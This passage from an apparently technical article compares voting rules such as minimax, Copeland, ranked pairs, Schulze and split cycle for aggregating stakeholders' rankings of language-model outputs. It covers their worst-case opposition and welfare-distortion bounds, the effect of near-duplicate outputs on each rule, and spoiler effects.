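This is a weak answer to a near-unanimous objection, because only two stakeholders belong to both of the majorities it relies on, and they are the two who already preferred B to A. In general, two majorities must share at least one member, who prefers x to z and z to y, and therefore x to y. So the two-step property guarantees only that at least one person prefers x to y, and exactly one person prefers B to A when the groups are k, k and 1.

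The same defence applies to A, because A beats B by 99–2 and B beats both D and E. The uncovered set consists of A, B and D, so membership gives no reason to prefer B to A or D. Requiring membership does rule out some poor choices, such as C here and d in the 15-stakeholder profile. Membership is more useful for limiting lost welfare than for showing that an output has support.

Two other Condorcet-consistent rules give a stronger reply:

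- *Ranked pairs* takes the head-to-head majorities in order of size, largest first. It accepts each one unless it would close a loop with those it has already accepted. The winner is the output with no accepted majority against it.
- The *Schulze rule* considers chains of majority wins that lead from one output to another, and measures each chain by its smallest majority. The winner's strongest chain to any rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

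*Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) shows that, under both rules, if a majority prefers y to the chosen output x, then a chain of majority wins leads from x to y, and every majority in the chain is at least as large as the one for y over x. Since 99 of the 101 stakeholders prefer A to B, B could be chosen only if a chain of majorities of 99 or more led from B to A. No such chain exists, and both rules choose A. A majority of 51 prefers D to A, but a chain of larger majorities leads from A to D, since 99 stakeholders prefer A to B and 52 prefer B to D.

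This requirement limits the opposition because the objection and the chain form a loop of L outputs, in which each majority is at least as large as the one behind the objection. No stakeholder can belong to all L majorities, so at most (L − 1)/L of the stakeholders support the objection. Pierczyński and Skowron also show that the whole loop lies inside the Smith set. If there is no Condorcet winner and the Smith set contains ℓ outputs, the opposition to the chosen output is therefore at most (ℓ − 1)/ℓ. The same limit applies to minimax, because its choice never has more opposition than another rule's choice.

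A developer can therefore have both the 1/m guarantee and a choice from the Smith set, but opposition can be higher in a particular profile. In the 15-stakeholder profile, ranked pairs and Schulze choose a, b or c, and ten stakeholders prefer one particular alternative to that choice. Choosing d would reduce that number to nine.

### When a majority agrees on several outputs

Minimax is at its weakest when most stakeholders prefer the same few outputs but disagree about which of them is best. Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, consider a group whose members all rank the same k outputs above all the others, in whatever order. They ask how large the group must be before a rule is certain to choose one of the k. The group's share must exceed these values:

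| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Minimax | 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 90% |
| Most first choices | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 91% |

If more than half of the stakeholders rank the same k outputs above all others, each of the k beats every output outside the k, so the Smith set lies within the k. Any rule that always chooses from the Smith set therefore chooses one of them. Minimax guarantees this only if the group exceeds (k − 1)/k of the stakeholders, when k is at least two. For the Borda rule, no threshold below 100 per cent works for every number of outputs.

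The loop argument explains the value for minimax. Let s be the group's share. Every unlisted output faces opposition of at least s, because the whole group prefers any of the k listed outputs to it. At least one listed output faces opposition of no more than (k − 1)/k from the others on the list, and only people outside the group could prefer an unlisted output to it. If s is greater than (k − 1)/k, minimax must choose one of the k. If s is smaller, disagreements within the group can give every listed output more opposition than an unlisted one. In the 15-stakeholder profile, nine people preferred a, b and c to d, but the group would have needed at least 11 people to guarantee that minimax wouldn't choose d.

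The effect grows with the number of outputs. Suppose that 900 stakeholders rank ten outputs, and 792 of them put d last. These 792 divide equally among the nine cyclic shifts of one ranking of the other outputs. The remaining 108 put d first and divide in the same way. Each of the other nine outputs then loses to one of its neighbours in the cycle by 800 to 100, while d loses to each of the nine by 792 to 108. Minimax chooses d, which 88 per cent of the stakeholders rank last, because its worst defeat is the smallest.

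Kondratev and Nesterov decline to say which threshold is best. With a low threshold, a bare majority that agrees on a list of outputs can always get one of them chosen, and everyone else can influence at most which one. They connect this with James Madison's warning that a united majority makes the rights of a minority insecure. A high threshold could protect minorities, but minimax is a poor way to get that protection because it also makes an unpopular output hard to block. Under minimax, a group that ranks one output last needs more than (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the stakeholders to be sure of excluding it, while under the Borda rule it needs only more than half. Kondratev and Nesterov count the Borda rule among the three rules that best protect minorities, because it combines weak majority power with strong veto power.

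### How many stakeholders find the output acceptable

Stakeholders who prefer another output may still be content with the chosen one. Pierczyński and Skowron therefore suppose that each stakeholder accepts every output down to some point in their ranking and none below it. The rule is given the rankings but not the cut-offs. To measure its error, they subtract the number of stakeholders who accept the chosen output from the number who accept the most widely accepted one, then divide by n. The result lies between 0 and 1.

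The share of stakeholders who accept another output y can exceed the share who accept the chosen output x by at most the share who prefer y to x, because anyone who accepts y but not x must rank y above x. If there is a Condorcet winner, every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it, so the difference is at most one half.

Without a Condorcet winner, no rule can rule out a large gap between the share of stakeholders who accept some other output and the share who accept the chosen one, as the shifted rankings again show. Take three equal groups with the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Suppose the rule chooses y, but the first group accepts only x, the second accepts all three outputs, and the third accepts z and x. Then everyone accepts x and only a third accept y, a gap of two thirds. By symmetry, the same can happen whichever output the rule chooses. With ℓ outputs in the Smith set,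 the unavoidable gap is (ℓ − 1)/ℓ.

Ranked pairs and Schulze never exceed this value, so Pierczyński and Skowron recommend both. They leave open whether any other natural rule does as well. Minimax, which they did not include in their comparison, also stays within the limit, because its opposition is never greater than that of ranked pairs. For the Borda rule and the count of first choices, the highest possible opposition is (m − 1)/m, which depends on the total number of outputs, not just the number in the Smith set. Instant runoff can reach 1 − 1/2^(m−1), or about 94 per cent with five outputs.

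The gap for Copeland's rule can be arbitrarily close to 1. In Pierczyński and Skowron's example with 100 voters, 49 rank the candidates 1, 2, 3 and accept only candidate 1, 49 rank them 3, 1, 2 and accept candidates 3 and 1, and two rank them 2, 3, 1 and accept all three. Everyone accepts candidate 1 and only two people accept candidate 2, but the three candidates tie under Copeland's rule, so a fixed tie-breaking order can select candidate 2. The 101-stakeholder profile can produce a similarly large gap without a tie. If the 50 accept only A, the 49 accept D, E and A, and the last two accept everything, then all 101 stakeholders accept A and only two accept B, but Copeland's rule chooses B.

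### When opinions are similar

The bounds so far allow for any profile, including ones in which preferences form a perfect cycle. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) studied how greater similarity in people's attitudes affects rules that require a supermajority to replace the status quo. Without restrictions on preferences, cycles remain possible under any requirement short of unanimity. Caplin and Nalebuff showed that a 64 per cent requirement removes all cycles if two conditions hold, one on each person's preferences and one on how preferences vary across the population.

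In the simplest version, each output is a point in a space whose axes might be length, caution and political stance. Each stakeholder has an ideal point and prefers outputs closer to it. The ideal points fill a convex region, meaning one with no gaps or dents. They are spread across it either evenly or with a concave density, which has a single peak or plateau and no long tails.

For any two outputs x and y, the people who prefer y are then those on y's side of a straight boundary halfway between the two. Under these conditions, if more than 64 per cent of the population lies on one side of such a boundary, the average of the ideal points lies on that side too. So if x is the available output closest to the average, at most 64 per cent can prefer any other output y, because otherwise the average would be closer to y than to x. When the ideal points fill the region evenly, the exact limit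 is one half in one dimension, 5/9 in two and about 58 per cent in three, and it rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, as dimensions are added.

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) relaxed the conditions considerably and presented the result as a multidimensional counterpart to Black's median voter theorem, with the mean voter in place of the median. The result means that opposition to minimax's choice never exceeds 64 per cent, however many outputs there are, because minimax does at least as well as the output closest to the average. The argument does not establish this limit for Copeland's rule.

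The conditions are least plausible when stakeholders disagree most deeply. If they form separate camps, with few people in between, their ideal points do not fill a convex region. Three equal camps with shifted rankings are enough for 67 per cent of stakeholders to prefer some other output to the chosen one. A developer could reasonably rely on the 64 per cent figure for prompts on which people differ by degrees, such as how much detail an answer should give, but not for prompts that divide them along religious or cultural lines.

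### Offering more than one output

A developer that can offer several outputs, such as a short list for users to pick from, can limit the opposition whatever the stakeholders' preferences. In *Condorcet Winning Sets*, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine count a stakeholder as opposed to a set only if they prefer the same outside output to every member of it. A set is a *Condorcet winning set* if no outside output is preferred to every member by a majority. The paper gives the example of a department that alternates its seminar between two time slots so that everyone can attend some of the time. By the paper's measure, the best set of size one is the minimax choice.

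Suppose there are six outputs and six equal groups whose rankings are cyclic shifts of one another. Any single output then has an opposition of five sixths. Offering outputs 3 and 6 together reduces this to one third, because most of the people who would replace one of them are content with the other.

Every profile has a winning set of at most five candidates, although Elkind, Lang and Saffidine believed that some profiles would need arbitrarily large ones. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* showed that six candidates are always enough, and Haoyu Song, Thành Nguyen and Young-San Lin then reduced the number to five. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a short version of the five-candidate proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*.

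1. Choose a number t between 0 and 1. A fixed-point theorem shows that there is a lottery over the outputs with a useful property. Say that a stakeholder ranks an output *high* if they prefer it to a random draw from the lottery with a probability greater than t. For every output, at most a share 1 − t of the stakeholders rank it high.
2. Draw k outputs from the lottery. A draw *covers* a stakeholder if they rank high every output that they prefer to the one drawn. Each draw misses a given stakeholder with a probability of at most t, so all k miss with a probability of at most t^k. Some set of k outputs therefore leaves at most a share t^k of the stakeholders uncovered.
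3. Anyone who prefers an output a to the whole set is either uncovered or ranks a high. The opposition is therefore at most 1 − t + t^k.

Choosing the best t for each k gives a limit of 75 per cent for two outputs, about 62 per cent for three, 53 per cent for four and 46.5 per cent for five. These limits hold however many outputs are available, whereas the limit for a single output, (m − 1)/m, approaches 100 per cent as m, the number available, grows.

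Five may be more than necessary. The smallest known profile in which two outputs are not enough has six outputs and six stakeholders, and nobody has found a profile that needs four. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) lists whether three always suffice as an open question. Ordinary cases may need even fewer. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine show that if stakeholders rank the outputs at random and greatly outnumber them, almost any pair is a winning set, because about two thirds of stakeholders will prefer at least one of the pair to any given third output.

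## How much welfare each rule can lose

Rankings don't record strength of preference, so we can't tell from them whether the 99 stakeholders who prefer A to B barely notice the difference or find B useless. Flanigan and colleagues give an example with 100 voters, of whom 50 prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a. Suppose the rule picks a. If each supporter of a gets a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, while each supporter of b gets 100 from b and 0 from a, total utility would have been 100 times higher with b. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the loss as large as we like without changing any rankings, and if the rule had picked b, we could swap the utilities. So no rule that picks one output from rankings can limit the loss unless we assume something about how strong preferences can be.

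If we assume that each stakeholder's utilities add up to 1, choosing the output with the most first choices loses at most a factor of m² in welfare, where m is the number of outputs. This is because at least 1/m of the stakeholders rank the winner first, and each of them gets at least 1/m from it. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the worst-case loss of any deterministic rule (one that uses no randomness) grows at least in proportion to m², and that the Borda rule's loss has no limit. With ten outputs, a factor of 100 is a weak guarantee, and most later work uses a different assumption.

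### Costs as distances

In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) place stakeholders and outputs in a common space, where stakeholders prefer closer outputs, as in the simplest version of Caplin and Nalebuff's model. The distance d(i, x) measures how badly output x serves stakeholder i. The space can have any number of dimensions, and the rule takes only the rankings as input. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

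Let C(x) be the sum of all stakeholders' distances to x. The *distortion* of a rule is the largest possible value of

C(chosen output) / C(cheapest output),

over all profiles and all distances that fit them. A rule with a distortion of 5 never chooses an output that costs more than five times as much as the cheapest.

No deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3. Suppose that half of the stakeholders prefer w, half prefer b, and the rule chooses w. Those who prefer b might be located at b, at a distance of 2 from w, while those who prefer w might be almost midway, at a distance of about 1 from each. For every pair of opposing stakeholders, the total distance is then about 3 to w and about 1 to b.

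### From support to cost

A short lemma relates an output's cost to the number of stakeholders who prefer it. Let D be the distance between w and b, and let α be the share of the n stakeholders who prefer w to b.

1. Anyone who prefers w to b is at least D/2 away from b. Their distances to w and b add up to at least D, and the distance to b is the larger of the two.
2. Therefore C(b) ≥ αnD/2.
3. Moving from b to w costs the people who prefer w nothing, and costs each of the others at most D. Therefore C(w) ≤ C(b) + (1 − α)nD.
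4. Step 2 gives nD ≤ 2C(b)/α. Putting this into step 3 gives C(w) ≤ (2/α − 1) C(b).

The limit is 3 if half of the stakeholders prefer w to b, 5 if a third do and 19 if a tenth do. More than half of the stakeholders prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival, so its social cost is always less than three times that of the best output. Condorcet-consistent rules can therefore exceed 3 only when there is no Condorcet winner.

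### Copeland's limit of 5

The lemma gives only a weak limit of 100 for the choice of B in the 101-stakeholder profile, because only two people prefer B to A. But Copeland's choice w either beats a given rival b directly or beats some third output z that beats b. Applying the lemma to each of the two steps limits the cost of w to 3 × 3 = 9 times that of b. Anshelevich and colleagues reduced this to 5 with a more careful argument. A shorter proof pairs off stakeholders, a technique Munagala and Wang used for their own rule in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019).

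Let cᵢ be stakeholder i's distance to b. If n is odd, we count everyone twice. Let P be a group of exactly half the stakeholders in which everyone prefers w to z, and let Q be a group of exactly half in which everyone prefers z to b. Then the number of people in both groups equals the number in neither, and the number only in P equals the number only in Q. So we can pair each person in neither group with someone in both, and each person only in P with someone only in Q.

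- If i is in both groups, i prefers w to b, so d(i, w) ≤ cᵢ.
- If i is in neither group and has partner j, then d(i, w) ≤ cᵢ + cⱼ + d(j, w) ≤ cᵢ + 2cⱼ.
- If i is only in P and has partner j, then d(i, w) ≤ d(i, z) ≤ cᵢ + cⱼ + d(j, z) ≤ cᵢ + 2cⱼ.
- For that partner j, who is only in Q, d(j, w) ≤ cⱼ + cᵢ + d(i, w) ≤ 3cⱼ + 2cᵢ.

Adding these up counts the distance to b five times for people only in Q and at most three times for everyone else, so C(w) is at most 5C(b).

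The 101-stakeholder profile almost reaches this limit. The following distances fit its rankings, if very small adjustments break the ties:

| Stakeholders | Ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 49 | D, E, A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B's total distance from the stakeholders is 249 and A's is 51, a ratio of 4.9. In larger profiles of the same family, the ratio tends to 5. Minimax chooses A here. At least 50 of the 101 stakeholders prefer A to any given rival, so A's total distance can never be more than 3.04 times that of another output, whatever the individual distances are.

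No deterministic rule that uses only the winner of each comparison can improve on 5. When three outputs form a cycle and such a rule picks one, the profile could be the one above without C and E, with the chosen output in B's place, the output that beats it in A's and the remaining one in D's. The winners alone don't distinguish this profile from others with the same cycle, because they don't show that A's majority over B is nearly unanimous and the other two are narrow.

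Copeland's limit also holds for other ways of combining costs. Anshelevich and colleagues show that the median stakeholder's cost is at most five times the lowest possible median, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee less. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* proves the same factor for the sum of the k largest costs, for every k at once. When k is 1, this limits the cost to the stakeholder whom the choice serves worst.

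### Minimax gets worse as outputs are added

With m outputs, at least 1/m of the stakeholders prefer the minimax choice to any given rival, so by the lemma its distortion is at most 2m − 1, which is 9 for five outputs and 39 for twenty. Anshelevich and colleagues found that the Borda rule and the count of first choices have a distortion of exactly 2m − 1.

Minimax comes close to this limit on a generalization of the earlier profile of 900 stakeholders and ten outputs. Slightly more than 1/(m − 1) of the stakeholders rank w first, and everyone else ranks it last. Each group divides equally among the cyclic shifts of the same ranking of the other outputs. Minimax chooses w because every other output's worst defeat is slightly larger than w's.

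Now suppose all the other outputs are at a single point and w is 2 away from it. Everyone who ranks w last sits at that point, and everyone who ranks w first sits midway between it and w. If a share s ranks w first, the average distance is s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s to w and s to any other output. The ratio of the two is 2/s − 1, which tends to 2m − 3 as s falls towards 1/(m − 1).

Both halves of this construction have precedents. Flanigan and colleagues use the same kind of profile against minimax in a different model of welfare, discussed below. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) places voters either midway or at the best candidate to show how much a rule can lose when it has little information about each voter's ranking. The construction and the lemma together put minimax's distortion between 2m − 3 and 2m − 1 when there are three or more outputs.

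In the 15-stakeholder profile, six people rank d first and nine rank it last. Minimax chooses d, whose total distance from the stakeholders can be 6 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 24, four times the total of 6 for each of a, b and c. Copeland's rule ties a, b and c, and none of these can have a total distance more than three times the smallest. Nine of the 15 stakeholders prefer each of them to d, so their totals can be at most 2.3 times d's. Among a, b and c, every majority in the cycle is 10–5, and Munagala and Wang proved that any choice from such a symmetrical cycle has a distortion of at most 3. In the profile of 900 stakeholders and ten outputs, minimax's choice can have a total distance of 1,692, almost 16 times the 108 for each of the others.

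Minimax therefore has the better guarantee on opposition and, with five or more outputs, the worse one on welfare. In its bad case, the people who rank w last may be nearly indifferent between the other outputs but still divide over them in a cycle, which gives each of those outputs a large majority against it. Minimax counts these majorities the same way as the majorities against w, although only the majorities against w reflect a large loss. In Copeland's bad case, nearly everyone prefers A to B, but the majorities linking B to A through D mean that A's total loss cannot be very small.

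This comparison is of worst cases, and minimax's worst case requires a long cycle of majority defeats. If following each output's worst defeat leads to a cycle of three outputs, at most two thirds of stakeholders prefer any one other output to minimax's choice, so the social cost of that choice is at most five times the lowest of any output. Under Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions, that share never exceeds 64 per cent, so the lemma limits the ratio to about 4.6.

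### How low distortion can go

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that some deterministic rule achieves a distortion of 3, and *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) proved it. Its rule picks an output a for which stakeholders can be matched one-to-one, possibly with themselves, so that each stakeholder i likes a at least as much as the first choice of their partner j. The difficult part is showing that such an output always exists. Given the matching, i's distance to a is at most i's distance to j's first choice, which is at most cᵢ + 2cⱼ. Summing over all pairs shows that a's total distance from the stakeholders is at most 3C(b).

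Plurality Veto, devised by Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe, is a simpler rule with the same distortion. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate among those that still have points. The last candidate with points wins.

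Plurality Veto is not Condorcet-consistent. In the 21-stakeholder example, A starts with eight points, B with seven and C with six. B can win although C is the Condorcet winner. This happens if the six stakeholders who rank C first take their turns first, followed by the seven who rank B first, the three with the ranking A, B, C, D and finally the five with A, C, B, D. A then runs out of points first, followed by C. But a developer can get both Condorcet consistency and the distortion bound by choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using Plurality Veto otherwise, since a Condorcet winner's distortion is below 3.

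Plurality Veto needs everyone's ranking, while minimax and Copeland's rule need only the table of head-to-head counts. The best distortion for a deterministic rule that uses only that table is still unknown. Munagala and Wang were the first to get below Copeland's distortion of 5, by relaxing the two-step property. Their rule chooses an output w such that, for every rival b, either at least 38.2 per cent of stakeholders prefer w to b, or at least 38.2 per cent prefer w to some third output z and at least 61.8 per cent prefer z to b. This gives a distortion of 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

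*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the range to 3.1128–3.9312. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, August 2026) narrowed it again, to 3.1828–3.8284. The new lower bound uses a table of head-to-head counts for 17 candidates. For each candidate, Lin and Wang found a profile that produces this table and in which the candidate's total distance from the voters is at least 3.1828 times that of the best candidate. A rule that uses only the table must choose the same candidate for every one of these profiles, including the one in which that candidate does badly. The full rankings therefore contain information about welfare that the head-to-head counts leave out.

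Using the sizes of majorities does not by itself reduce distortion. Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule all use them, but minimax has higher distortion than Copeland's rule, and so do the other two when there are many outputs. Gkatzelis and colleagues report Kempe's finding that the distortion of ranked pairs and the Schulze rule grows as the square root of the number of outputs.

Plurality Veto's advantage over Copeland's rule also depends on people ranking outputs exactly by distance. In *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) let voters make mistakes, more often when two candidates are almost equally far away. In one version, a voter who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x higher 80 per cent of the time. With many voters, Copeland's distortion is then at most 2, while Plurality Veto's grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number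 of candidates. Plurality Veto relies on first and last places, which are sensitive to errors when there are many candidates, whereas Copeland's rule relies on pairwise majorities, which average the errors out. This is a good reason to prefer Copeland's rule when raters are tired or hurried, despite its higher worst-case distortion.

### Whether distances suit text outputs

Anshelevich and colleagues suggest that the distance between a voter and a candidate could be the number of issues on which they disagree. Outputs could be compared with a stakeholder's ideal answer in the same way, using features such as whether they include religious context, whether they take a side, and whether they are long or short. If all stakeholders weight these features the same way, the number of mismatches is a proper distance.

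Treating costs as distances fails if a feature matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. Suppose that 90 stakeholders slightly prefer a terse output w, at a cost of 0.1 each, to an output b with a sentence of context, at a cost of 0.2 each. The other ten find w insulting, at a cost of 10 each, and b has no cost to them. The total cost is then 109 for w and 18 for b, a ratio of about 6. Because 90 per cent prefer w, the lemma would limit the ratio to 1.22. No distances can produce these costs. If each of the 90 is 0.1 from w and 0.2 from b, then w and b are at most 0.3 apart, so nobody's costs for the two can differ by more than 0.3, but the ten stakeholders' costs differ by 10.

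The triangle inequality thus excludes many of the cases a developer would worry about on a sensitive prompt, where a few people have far more at stake than the rest. For this reason, Flanigan and colleagues doubt that real elections satisfy it. We can't test this from rankings, because every possible profile is consistent with some set of distances that satisfies the inequality. We also can't tell from rankings whether a distance of 2 is as bad for one person as for another, which *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* assumes.

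Cai and colleagues defend the model on other grounds. A rule with low distortion has to do reasonably well in every space that fits the rankings, which suggests that it doesn't behave unreasonably, even if no particular space describes reality. This is a fair argument for using distortion to compare rules, but it doesn't justify expecting Copeland's choice to be at most five times as bad for people as the best output.

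A developer could also ask stakeholders how strongly they prefer one output to another. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) shows that knowing how strong preferences are can reduce distortion to 2, lower than any deterministic rule can achieve from rankings alone. That result also assumes distances, but even without that assumption, the answers would reveal a group like the ten above.

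### If stakeholders care about one another

Flanigan and colleagues drop the distances and allow any non-negative utilities. They assume instead that people give some weight to the common good when they rank. A stakeholder with *public spirit* γ, a number between 0 and 1, ranks outputs by

(1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility of all stakeholders.

When γ = 0, each stakeholder ranks outputs by their own welfare, and when γ = 1, everyone ranks them by total welfare. Distortion is now the welfare of the best output divided by that of the chosen one.

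Let W(x) be the average utility of x and let z = (1 − γ)/γ. If someone ranks w above b even though b is better for the group, their own utility from w must make up the difference, so it is at least (W(b) − W(w))/z. If a share α ranks w above b, then W(w) is at least α times this amount, and rearranging gives

W(b)/W(w) ≤ 1 + z/α.

For Copeland's choice, α is at least one half in each of the two steps, so the distortion is at most (2z + 1)². For the minimax choice, α is at least 1/m, so the distortion is at most mz + 1. Flanigan and colleagues show that Copeland's bound is exact and that minimax's distortion is at least (m − 1)z + 1.

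At γ = 0.5, z is 1 and Copeland's distortion is 9. The large profiles in the 101-stakeholder family show how this happens. Almost half of the people have the ranking A, B, C, D, E, and almost all the others have D, E, A, B, C. Suppose the first group get 18 from A, 2 each from B and C, and nothing from D or E, while the second group get 6 each from D and E and nothing from the rest. The averages are then close to 9 for A, 3 for D and E, and 1 for B and C. People in the first group get 2 more from B than from D, but D's average is 2 higher, so the two tie and they can rank B above D. The second group get 6 more from D than from A, but A's average is 6 higher, so they can rank D above A. Copeland's rule chooses B, which gives the stakeholders about a ninth of the welfare that A would.

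For minimax, distortion at γ = 0.5 lies between m and m + 1. With five outputs it is at most 6, better than Copeland's 9, but with twenty it is at least 20. In general, minimax's guarantee is at least as good as Copeland's when m is at most 4/γ, and Copeland's is at least as good when m is at least 4/γ + 1.

| Public spirit γ | Copeland's distortion | Minimax's distortion with 20 outputs | Minimax at least as good up to |
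|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 20–21 | 8 outputs |
| 0.25 | 49 | 58–61 | 16 outputs |
| 0.1 | 361 | 172–181 | 40 outputs |

The number of outputs at which Copeland's rule overtakes minimax depends on how much stakeholders care about one another. In the distance model, it is four or five. If stakeholders are mostly self-interested, it is much larger, but with that many outputs both rules' guarantees are too weak to be of much use.

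Flanigan and colleagues suggest deliberation among citizens as a way to increase public spirit. A developer could let raters discuss a prompt before ranking the outputs, or instruct them to consider everyone the answer affects, although an instruction will probably have less effect than a discussion. Not everyone has to become more public-spirited, because Copeland's bound gets worse by only a constant factor if a sizeable minority of stakeholders, approaching half, have no public spirit.

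## Near-duplicate outputs and the rules that withstand them

The profiles so far have started from a fixed list of outputs. A developer usually gets that list by sampling from a language model, and the sample may contain the same answer several times. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer to a prompt, each of which can appear in many wordings, orders and lengths. The number of versions of an answer on the list depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want, so ideally it would not affect which answer wins.

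Nicolaus Tideman turned this idea into a formal condition in 1987. Outputs are *near-duplicates*, or *clones*, if every stakeholder ranks them with no other output in between. *Independence of clones* requires that removing one clone never changes whether a given output outside the group wins, or whether some member of the group wins, though it may change which member wins. Clones need not be equally good. In the 101-stakeholder profile, B and C are clones even though everyone prefers B to C.

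### How duplicates mislead minimax and Copeland's rule

In the 15-stakeholder profile, everyone ranks a, b and c either all above d or all below it, so they could be three paraphrases of one answer. If the list contains only a and d, a wins by 9–6. If it also contains b, a beats b by 10–5 and is still the Condorcet winner. Adding c creates a cycle in which each paraphrase loses to another by 10–5, and minimax chooses d, although nobody has changed their mind about d.

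Minimax can fail in this way only when an answer has at least three versions. With two, the version that wins the comparison between them has the same worst defeat as it would have alone. Extra versions can only hurt their own answer, because an output outside the group has the same result against each of them. Someone who wanted d to win could therefore add paraphrases of a. Schulze (2018) reports in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that Tideman criticized minimax for allowing this kind of strategic nomination.

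Minimax also goes wrong only if the majorities between the paraphrases are wider than the majorities that defeat d. If stakeholders hardly care which paraphrase they get and rank them at random, a large panel will produce only narrow majorities between them, so d's defeats must be narrow too. In a panel of 15, however, random ranking will split the panel 10–5 or wider between any two given paraphrases about 30 per cent of the time.

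Copeland's rule goes wrong in a different way. In the 101-stakeholder profile, B and C are clones, and so are D and E. Without C and E, the three remaining outputs form a cycle and tie under Copeland's rule, while minimax still chooses A. Each duplicate gives an extra win to the better version of its own answer and to any answer that beats it. The following table shows the effect of different lists, where A′ is an invented duplicate that everyone ranks immediately below A:

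| Outputs on the list | Copeland's choice | Minimax's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | three-way tie | A |
| A, B, C, D | A and B tie | A |
| A, B, D, E | B and D tie | A |
| A, B, C, D, E | B | A |
| A, A′, B, C, D | A | A |
| A, A′, B, D, E | D | A |

Copeland's rule can thus choose any of the three answers, depending on which two the model phrased twice. This problem arises only when majorities cycle. A Condorcet winner beats every other output and all of their clones, so adding those clones cannot displace it under any Condorcet-consistent rule.

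### Ranked pairs, Schulze and split cycle

Ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and split cycle are Condorcet-consistent and independent of clones. All three choose A from the 101 stakeholders' rankings.

Ranked pairs reaches this result in four steps, taking the largest majorities first:

1. It accepts the 101–0 majorities for B over C and for D over E.
2. It accepts the 99–2 majorities for A over B and for A over C.
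3. It accepts the 52–49 majorities for B and C over D and E. The order is now A, B, C, D, E.
4. It rejects the 51–50 majorities for D and E over A, because each would close a loop.

Under the Schulze rule, A wins because its strongest chain of majorities to each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest chain back. The strength of a chain is its smallest majority:

| Rival | Strongest chain from A | Strength | Strongest chain back to A | Strength |
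|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A → B | 99 | B → D → A | 51 |
| C | A → C | 99 | C → D → A | 51 |
| D | A → B → D | 52 | D → A | 51 |
| E | A → B → E | 52 | E → A | 51 |

Holliday and Pacuit (2021) introduced *split cycle* in *Split Cycle*. The rule finds the majority or majorities with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards them all at once. An output wins if it loses none of the remaining comparisons. In this profile, every cycle includes D's or E's one-vote majority over A. Split cycle discards both majorities, so A wins. B and C still lose to A, and D and E still lose to B.

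Holliday and Pacuit show that split cycle selects an output exactly when each majority against it is no larger than the strongest chain of majorities leading from it back to the rival output. Pierczyński and Skowron used the same requirement to limit opposition, so their limit applies to every split cycle winner. The winners under ranked pairs and Schulze are always among the split cycle winners.

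In the 15-stakeholder profile, split cycle and Schulze tie a, b and c, because the three majorities between them are equal. Ranked pairs chooses one of the three, depending on the order of the equal majorities. If a, b and c are paraphrases, the developer can use any of them.

Duplicates don't affect the Schulze rule because clones have identical margins against every outside output. Suppose a chain between two outsiders enters a group of clones at one member and leaves from another. It could leave directly from the first member without becoming weaker, and any other member could take that one's place. The number of clones therefore doesn't change the strength of the strongest chains between outsiders, or between an outsider and the group.

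Thomas Zavist and Tideman found in 1989 that the original version of ranked pairs could violate independence of clones when two majorities were equal. They fixed this by breaking ties with one designated voter's ranking, which gives that voter more influence than the rest. Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman suggested avoiding this by counting an output as a winner if it wins under at least one choice of designated voter.

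### Spoilers that are not duplicates

Adding an output that is not a near-duplicate can also distort a result. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, then the Democrat, then the Progressive. Another 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican, and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. Without the Republican, the Democrat beats the Progressive by 66–34. With all three, instant runoff eliminates the Democrat, who has the fewest first places, and the Progressive wins. Instant runoff is independent of clones, but that property doesn't apply here because the Republican is not a clone of either rival.

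Holliday and Pacuit call a rule *immune to spoilers* if an output x that wins without y still wins when y is added, provided that a majority prefers x to y and y doesn't win. Copeland's rule is immune because adding y gives x one more pairwise win, and no other output already in the set can gain more than one. Minimax is immune because adding y doesn't make x's worst defeat any worse and can't make any other output's worst defeat smaller.

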